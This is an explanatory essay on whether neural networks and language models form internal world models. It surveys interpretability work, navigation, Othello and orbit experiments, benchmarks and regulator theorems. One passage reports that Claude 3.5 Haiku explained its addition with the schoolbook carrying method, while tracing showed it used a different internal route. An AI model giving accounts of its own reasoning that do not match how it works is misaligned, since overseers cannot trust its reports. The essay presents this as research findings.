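Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found nothing like this in four language models with between 6 and 70 billion weights. To find the parts of the network that matter for a problem such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the first answer, 158, towards the second, 38. In an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the layers that produce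 the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough.

Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers. For example, one fires when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the answers in that range. No neuron finds the answer by itself, but several together can single it out. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of answers that end in 8, and a third does the same for answers from 140 to 165. Then 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely.

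Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into recognisable types of rule. They conclude that the models combine many rules, each too vague to give the answer on its own, rather than following a general procedure or recalling memorised sums. About 45% of the most important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. So the models use partly separate rules for addition and subtraction, even though subtraction undoes addition.

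These experiments used numbers up to 1,000 and required an immediate answer. They don't show how a model behaves when it can write out its working, or whether larger models organise arithmetic better.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, does addition. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation made of units that are easier to interpret, called *features*, and mapped which features influenced which. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. This method is more orderly than a collection of unrelated rules, but it differs from the column addition taught in school.

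When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but developed a separate way of doing it through training on sums. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this mismatch with the mistaken accounts that people sometimes give of their own mental processes. For both people and models, a sensible explanation is poor evidence of how they reached an answer.

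### The same picture from different networks

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that how untidy a network is inside can matter even when its answers are right. They used networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and gives its colour, so researchers can display what each unit contributes as a picture of its own.

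Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software generated variations on them. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures. The pictures looked almost identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one particular weight opened and closed the mouth while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the ordinarily trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face.

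They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one thing also disturbs others that should be independent of it. They hypothesise that ordinary training often produces this disorder, including in large models, where it could make it harder for the models to handle new situations, produce new ideas and keep learning.

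The experiment shows that a network's output alone isn't enough to judge how well organised the network is. A well-organised network and a badly organised one can both get every pixel right, and the difference appears only when someone tries to change something. Whether this applies to large language models is much less certain. They learn from trillions of words, while each trained network here learned a single picture, so training put little pressure on it to represent the mouth separately from the jaw.

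There is also some evidence of order in large networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how the internal directions that promote different words are arranged in different networks. It finds that the arrangements in language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. This suggests that separate networks arrive at similar relations between concepts, but they could still use those concepts in a fractured way.

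### Two-step questions without written reasoning

In the addition study, Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a question that takes two steps. The model's features for Texas became active, and then its features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step route. They could not have told from a correct answer alone how much each route contributed.

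More recent work tests this kind of silent reasoning on a larger scale. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several Claude models with a new tool, the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activity affect the network's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages to get a table of numbers, *J*. The lens then turns any activity *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

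lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* is the network's final step from activity to token scores, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the ones the activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The lens can bring up a word that nobody thought to look for, unlike a probe, which finds only the fact that a researcher has trained it to find.

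One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the right answer for the substituted concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

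The model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "ant" direction already contained a little of the answer "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Longer chains can also occur. When Opus 4.5 had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the lens first, then 42, then 49. Even if rough rules like those in the older models produce each step, the steps follow the right order.

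Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of what a probe detects affects the network's answer. They built probe directions for the unspoken concept in 90 two-step questions, then split each direction into a part made up of a few lens words and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. Most of what the probe picked up had little influence of its own on the answer.

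### Shared information and separate habits

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model's information is integrated by making the same swap, from "France" to "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. All the answers changed to China's. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit should not have changed every answer.

The swap worked less well on other subjects. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the intended answer 76 times, or 101 times when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The failures may mean that the model handles some subjects outside any shared store. They may also reflect limits of the lens, which covers only concepts with single-token names and may not match how the model represents small numbers.

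Clearer evidence of a division comes from a passage in Spanish. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, when a passage had lines of a fixed width, changing the model's internal count of characters changed the count it reported but not where it broke the line.

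The model therefore seems to share information across some tasks and use separate routines for others. Separate routines can give consistent answers because they normally get the same facts from the text. But a correction to one may not reach the other, much as the hospital's pharmacy did not see the ward's updated list.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each point in the text, over a range of layers. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or the classification of reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, apparently because writing replaced some of the computation it would otherwise have done internally.

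These are among the most direct results so far on large commercial models. They are evidence against the view that such models are only patchworks, and also against the view that everything the models do depends on one integrated world model. The shared directions accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in activity, and much of the models' competent behaviour remained without them.

The lens may still give a skewed picture. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow and carry through the network in a consistent way. A less coherent feature could be important in the model but hard to see with the lens. Independent checks of the findings have begun, and Neel Nanda's part of the external commentary includes a replication of some of them on a model with public weights.

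The lens also produces only a list of words, so it can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active at once, but not whether the model has connected them as "a spider has eight legs". Gurnee and colleagues think the models may well organise such concepts into relations that the lens can't detect. Finding them matters a great deal for the question of world models, because a list of the right concepts doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed.

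## Accurate predictions from a patchwork of rules

Probes and edits can reveal what information a network holds while it does its usual task. Researchers can also test a network without examining or editing its internals, by changing the task slightly and checking whether its answers are still consistent with each other. In the best-known experiments of this kind, networks that made almost perfect predictions failed at related tasks that a coherent model of the world would have made easy.

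### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built a working version of the navigator in the taxi. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and used records of real taxi rides to generate routes. They wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. They then trained networks to predict the next direction, without ever showing them a map. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets. A third learned from shortest routes calculated after the researchers varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and it performed much like the first.

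On trips that weren't in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from its activity in 91% of cases.

This is weaker evidence of an internal street map than it looks. Vafa and colleagues show why with a variant of the game Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is closed only when it is full.

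The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, suggests a better test. If two states differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that checks one move at a time can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this idea.

*Sequence compression* measures whether a network treats equivalent situations alike. On a grid, going east and then north leads to the same corner as going north and then east. If the destination is also the same, both routes should have the same possible continuations. The score is the share of such cases in which the network allows the same continuations after both routes. A network "allows" a direction if it gives that direction a probability above 1%.

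*Sequence distinction* measures whether a network treats different states differently. For two different states, the researchers list the shortest sequences of directions that are possible from the first but not from the second. *Recall* is the share of these sequences that the network also treats as possible only from the first state. *Precision* is the share of the sequences the network treats this way that really are possible only from the first state.

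| Training routes | Valid routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 10% | 20% | 69% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The network trained on shortest routes has a low distinction score partly because of its training data. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, which would lower its score. The network's poor compression score is harder to explain this way. Two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, have the same shortest continuations, yet the network usually treated them as different.

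The last column of the table shows how much worse the network performed when, at each step, the researchers had a 1% chance of replacing its direction with a random legal one. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. But all the streets stayed open in the experiment. The network only had to continue from a corner it hadn't chosen, which is easier than learning that the map has changed.

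The training routes averaged about 38 directions. With a 1% chance of a detour at each direction, roughly 1 − 0.99³⁸, or 32%, of routes should have had at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour nearly always ruined the route, as it might for the memoriser whose rules cover only the usual routes.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the directions of the network trained on random walks. They plotted 6,400 of its routes on Manhattan's real intersections, using real streets wherever they could. The map had impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and many streets that passed over others. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

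But the same network handled detours well. Even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its directions at random, 74% of its routes were valid. Its implied map was impossible in places, but it was still good enough for the network to recover from almost any wrong turn. A low coherence score therefore doesn't show that a system will fail at the next task.

The training data made a similar difference in Othello. A network trained on championship games scored poorly on both measures and failed immediately when the researchers forced moves on it. One trained on random legal games scored well and played almost perfectly whatever moves they forced. Vafa suggests that random games cover the full range of moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. Expert examples may therefore be a poor way to teach a network how a world works.

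### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for tides, falling objects and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

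The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. This gave 20 billion tokens to train a network with 109 million weights. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A planet doesn't move far in one step, so even repeating its last position gives a good score, but the network's average squared error over one step was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from doing that.

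To find out how the network made these predictions, the researchers examined its *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to fill gaps in one way when the data allow several. Given the numbers 2, 4 and 6, most people continue with 8, although infinitely many other formulas fit. A physicist who sees a few measurements of a planet will extrapolate from its state (its mass, position and velocity). A network with a world model should also extrapolate from the state when it learns a new task from a few examples.

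The *inductive bias probe* tests this. It differs from the probes described earlier, which read facts from a network's activity. One of the worlds in the study is much like the token on five squares: the network reads a list of moves to the left, moves to the right and pauses. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1. They take 100 lists of moves, label each by the square where it ends, and *fine-tune* the network on them, which means continuing its training on this new task. Then they ask it to label other lists. Two lists that end on square 3 should get the same label, however different their moves. The researchers repeat this with 100 random sets of labels and calculate two scores:

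respecting state = P(same label | same square)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different squares).

They rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that labelled every input 0 would score perfectly on respecting state but would not distinguish one state from another.

A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, always made legal moves in this small world but scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing between states. An older type of network, which updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Othello-GPT is also a transformer and can't update its board after every move.

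For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were simple functions of these numbers. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then tried a task that should have been easy for anyone with Newton's theory. They fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which is

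*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five left out distance altogether. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample, so the search was able to find it.

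Vafa and colleagues showed that the network's force predictions do not yield a single law, and certainly not Newton's. They say the network behaves "as if" it built a different law for each sample, but the evidence does not establish that it contains five absurd theories of gravity. The search has to return some formula even if the force predictions are bad, so the formulas may describe little more than errors.

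Fine-tuning also changes the network being tested. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this kind of "invasive adaptation" corrupts the physics a network has learned. If so, a poor result after fine-tuning might not show what the network had learned before.

### Enough of the board to find legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also ran the inductive bias probe on networks trained on Othello. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state, about the same as an untrained copy, and 0.62 for distinguishing it, worse than the untrained copy's 0.84. This need not contradict the original Othello-GPT studies, which found that the network had an accurate record of the board and used it. A network can use this record to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something else from 100 examples.

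Fine-tuning one network to write out the whole board gave a clue to what the networks relied on. The network often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves, which was all that its original training required. On new tasks, the networks also tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same moves.

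This is a precise example of how a network can predict well without a full world model. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, but they are still different states because they can lead to different positions later. A network that treats them as the same can predict the next legal move just as well, but it may do worse on a task that depends on how the discs are arranged.

Training on Othello taught the transformer more about the board than its probe scores might suggest, even if it didn't rely on the board when given few examples. When the researchers fine-tuned it to say whether black or white had more discs, its accuracy was 96%, compared with 75% for a network that hadn't learned Othello first. Across the five types of network in the study, those with better probe scores also tended to do better on such tasks.

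### A reply with ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced much of the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and turned each interval into a token. The tokens don't show which intervals are neighbours, so the network has to learn from the data which positions are close together.

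Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it hadn't learned to represent position well. A linear probe for position had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds in the network's representation of space. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. This evidence doesn't depend on fine-tuning, so the worry about invasive adaptation doesn't apply.

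In a simpler simulation with one coordinate, they measured how the quality of the learned map depends on the number of intervals, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33).

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Finer intervals make each position more precise but give the network fewer examples of each one.

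One solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than using tokens. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and its planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used numbers outperformed those that used tokens at every amount of data tested.

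These networks still didn't learn Newton's model. When a network could refer back to 100 earlier positions, probes could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network had found something like Kepler's approach, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it.

Forces appeared when the researchers limited the network to the two most recent positions. In Newton's physics, two positions are enough for a good prediction if the time step Δ*t* is short:

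**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration **a** caused by the sun's pull. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse in the ordinary way, so to predict well, a network has to compute something like the acceleration. The R² rose to about 0.999 for force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

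This doesn't show that the short-window network would have passed the original test. Liu and colleagues used probes to look for forces and did not repeat the fine-tuning. Their task was also easier, because every orbit had one planet and the same strength of gravity, whereas the suns in the earlier study had different masses.

### A limit of prediction or of one set-up

The five nonsensical laws now look mostly like the result of one set-up. The network couldn't locate planets accurately, so it had little chance of finding the law of gravity, and a generic network with better inputs can represent forces. Vafa himself says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the question was whether models had made this step so far, not whether they could.

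But Liu and colleagues also found that better prediction didn't lead to the deeper theory. The networks with long windows made more accurate forecasts than those with short windows, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. They got Newton's model by shortening the window, which took away information that made Kepler's model work better. They had to know which theory they wanted in order to choose that restriction.

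The simulations left out the pull between planets, so every orbit stayed an ellipse. Kepler's model described these orbits exactly, and the network could predict them without learning Newton's laws. If planets had disturbed one another or a star had passed nearby, ellipses would have failed and a network that calculated forces would probably have predicted better. Neither experiment included such events. What a network learns from prediction therefore depends on whether its training data include cases where a shallow model fails. Similarly, a network trained on random walks learned more about Manhattan than one trained on shortest routes.

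The ellipse model uses one compact description to predict how the state will change in every orbit, so it isn't a patchwork of rules either. But it leaves out gravity, like the orrery in Andreas's ranking. The two orbit studies therefore show that training for accurate prediction can produce a poorly organised network, a compact model without causes or a representation of the forces.

### Tests of general language models

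All the orbit networks learned only from simulated data. Large language models, by contrast, have physics textbooks in their training data, and almost any recent one can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues tested whether three such models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would apply the law without a hint. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with numbers attached to ten of them, and had to supply the missing numbers. Each number was the strength of the gravitational force at that position, but the prompt called the numbers only "outcomes".

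In the example prompt, one of the known outcomes is 0.0000291, when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying this outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. A solver who guessed that the outcome was a force could fill in the rest of the list by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at each position. Most of the models' answers were poor. The models could recite the law but either didn't recognise a situation that called for it or failed to carry out the calculation. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

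Older models showed a clearer patchwork on the pulley problems in *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025). The researchers described each pulley system in the code of a drawing program and asked for its mechanical advantage, the factor by which the pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a weight. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which is a reasonable rule of thumb because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage.

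Robertson and Wolff then paired working systems with useless ones that had the same number of pulleys. When the parts of the useless system were scattered at random, the models picked the working system 81% of the time. In one case GPT-4 chose correctly but explained that the working system had more pulleys, although both had three. The models couldn't trace the force along the rope, so when the useless system looked properly connected but couldn't transfer any force to the weight, their accuracy fell to 51%, no better than chance.

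Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test newer models on larger invented worlds. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well eight models could predict changes in simulated worlds. To get a perfect score of 1, a model had to predict every changed fact, with its exact new value, and no false changes. When given explicit rules, the best models scored 0.56 to 0.72. When given only a general description of the processes, all eight scored 0.03 to 0.15. Scores rose to 0.16 to 0.53 when the models could act and see the true result after each step.

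Chen and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models depend on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the worlds work. That seems too harsh. Someone who knows that a stove heats water, but not how fast, can't give the temperature after ten minutes. The models did considerably better at identifying which rules would take effect, with scores of 0.28 to 0.50, so they had some of the structure but lacked the numbers.

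A more revealing part of the test required the models to keep a world's records up to date as a story unfolded. In one of the paper's illustrations, a courier must bring a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate. A model might record that the gate is open without recording that the guard ever received the card. The final state could then be right even though the events leading to it made no sense. Cause and effect was the weakest area for seven of the eight models on the easiest tasks and for all eight on the hardest. On average, the models satisfied 68% of the causal requirements when the benchmark supplied the objects and rules, but only 36% when they had to create these themselves.

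*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested eleven models on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The models read reports from a game in progress and forecast quantities such as each side's wealth. They also inferred hidden facts, such as how aggressive a civilisation was, and predicted the effects of a change, such as more or less money in a treasury. The researchers could find the real effect by saving a game, making the change and running both versions.

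Success at ordinary forecasting didn't guarantee success at the other tasks. GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities but ranked the civilisations' hidden traits slightly worse than chance. For the effects of changes, Li and colleagues used the score

*C* = 1 − Σ|predicted effect − real effect| / Σ|real effect|.

A model that always predicted no effect would score 0. If the real effect were 10 and a model predicted 25, it would score −0.5. On the main set of games, all eleven models scored below 0, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of a change better than chance but got its size wrong. Their forecasts also moved in response to sham changes that should have had almost no effect. Claude Opus 5's forecasts moved 88% as much for these as for real changes.

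This is close to what one would expect from a system that can continue trends but has only a rough idea of what causes them. The weakness also had practical consequences in a smaller experiment, where the models advised an agent playing the game. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the agent's score by an estimated 1.3 to 1.4 points, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by about 0.7, even though Kimi K3 was better at forecasting quantities.

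However, much of the gap came from missing knowledge about this particular game. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its overall score rose from 28 to 51 out of 100. It also predicted effects better when it wrote and ran its own simulator instead of answering directly. An AI that handles an unfamiliar world badly may therefore still be able to build a good explicit model of it.

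Newer models seem to do better than the ones that counted pulleys, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Neither benchmark included the strongest models available by December 2026. Most of the eight models in *World Agent* were smaller, cheaper versions, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used only medium reasoning effort in the Freeciv games. The results are good evidence that capable language models can forecast accurately without equally good causal knowledge, but weaker evidence of how large that gap is in the best models.

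### Marcus's argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes such failures to language models' lack of proper world models. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world. Ordinary software has one, such as a database or a chessboard stored in memory. He argues that nobody can point to a place in a language model that holds all its information about a person, or to a procedure that updates that information.

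Marcus's main example is chess. Models play the opening well because their training data contain the same opening moves many times. By the middle of the game, the position is usually new, and the models begin to make illegal moves. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make an illegal move after as few as four moves. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen can't jump over a knight and then try to do that in a game. Marcus concludes that the models mimic fragments of text and never combine them into a working model of the board.

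The best counterargument is that some networks have learned world models. Marcus accepts Othello as one solid case, but says that nobody has found a world model in anything more complicated. The network trained on random Othello games played almost perfectly after forced moves, and the one trained on random walks through a city of 4,580 intersections recovered from nearly every detour. Both learned by predicting the next token, and nobody built in a board or a map. Liu and colleagues then got a generic network to represent gravitational forces. These cases show that the method can produce usable models of at least small worlds, so a failure elsewhere may be due to the training data or the form of the input.

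Marcus's demand for something like a database is also stricter than the ordinary idea of a world model. The experiment that swapped "France" for "China" inside Claude changed several different answers at once, although no one could have pointed to a row in a table. Marcus allows in a footnote that a broad enough definition of "state" might include any sort of model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a model has to be explicit, and less about whether one exists at all.

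An illegal move shows that a system doesn't always apply a correct model of the board. It is only weak evidence that the system has no model, because a system with an unreliable one would make the same mistake. Marcus chose his examples because they were errors, and most come from AI models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how often such errors occur now.

These objections weaken his general claim more than his queen example. A system that drew on one integrated model of chess would use the same rule to explain a move and to choose it. ChatGPT apparently had the rule in a form that worked for explaining moves but not reliably for choosing them, much as o3 could have stated Newton's law but didn't use it to fill in a list of forces. Such cases suggest that a model may be unable to use on one task what it can state on another, but they don't show that it has no world model.

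## Whether broad competence requires a world model

Researchers have been looking since at least 1970 for a proof of what every competent system must contain, which experiments on particular networks can't show. The most recent proofs show that one kind of broad competence requires information about how the world changes. But the competence they assume is much broader than answering hard questions correctly, and they don't specify how a system stores the information.

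### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. A *regulator* is anything that acts to control outcomes in spite of disturbances. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The wind, the light and the bird's angle are disturbances, and the hunter's brain is the regulator. Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcomes vary. If outcome *z* occurs with probability *p*(*z*), the best regulator has the lowest possible entropy,

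*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero if the same thing always happens. By this measure, a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.

The best regulator of a system, meaning the one whose outcomes vary least, must always produce the same outcome from a given state. If its actions in that state sometimes led to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B, it could make the outcomes vary less by favouring whichever was already more common. Since all its actions in a given state lead to the same outcome, it might as well always take the same one. The simplest best regulator is therefore a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system, and they conclude that a brain must form models of its environment if it is to be good at keeping its owner alive.

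The good regulator theorem proves less than its slogan suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) objects that a regulator could simply copy its input to its output and still count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so it never has to work anything out. In the game with a token on five squares, the memorised rule "always push right" would count as a model, although it contains no information about how many squares there are or how often the motor misfires.

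A broader version of the theorem has the same weakness. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, if the agent can keep itself or its surroundings in a good state, as a thermostat does when it holds a room between 19 and 25 °C. But the beliefs can be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the agent. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how many simple artificial creatures perform their tasks with no apparent model.

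### A repair that depends on many possible tasks

Wentworth repairs the theorem by having the regulator receive some information and select what to keep before it is told which task it must perform.

Suppose a traveller looks at the sky at breakfast but doesn't learn until noon what they have to decide. If the only possible decision is whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 30%, the traveller needs to remember only whether the chance was above or below 30%. Other decisions, such as whether to move a wedding indoors, have other thresholds. If enough different decisions could come up, the traveller has to remember the chance of rain itself.

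The theorem has four conditions. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, it must carry information from one time to another, and it must carry as little as it can. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator keeps is equivalent to

P(state | first observation).

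This is a much better argument for an internal model, because the regulator has to hold the information internally while it waits. The argument depends on limited storage, since a traveller with unlimited memory could keep a photograph of the sky and work out the chance of rain later. Also, the regulator keeps only a state record with probabilities attached, not a transition model.

A single task requires far less. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for one goal contains *n* log *m* bits of information about a world with *n* states and *m* actions. For five squares and two commands, that is 5 × log₂ 2 = 5 bits. This is enough to record which way to push from each square, but not how often a push works.

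### Adapting to a changed world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after the world changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. Suppose the treatment lowers fevers. A doctor who knows only that fever and infection occur together would wrongly conclude that most of these patients have no infection. One who knows that infection causes fever would realise that patients whose fever the treatment has removed may still have an infection.

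Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes nearly the best decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. This holds for almost all decision problems of the kind they study. The reconstruction combines changes in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision switches. When the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the model's error is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

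The range of changes is very wide, because it includes changes to every variable that matters, in any mixture. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the world they are about, such as judging a patient's risk, which excludes moving a piece in a game.

### The theorem of 2025

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned to agents that do affect the world, and that pursue new goals while the world's rules stay the same. They asked whether such agents could do without a world model, as Brooks had proposed. Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities P(next state | state, action). The agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The game with five squares meets all these conditions.

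A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach square 5, then return to square 2". Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it must judge which is more likely to work.

The *failure rate*, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The agent has to meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*.

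Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give goals to such an agent and observe its choices can estimate every transition probability. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability *P* | Failure rate δ | Depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
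| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

At depth 2 the guarantee is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101 it is fairly tight, and goals about four times as deep would halve the error. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of what the best agent could on goals of depth 901, we can still estimate the probability from its choices to within 0.07.

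### Reading a probability from a choice

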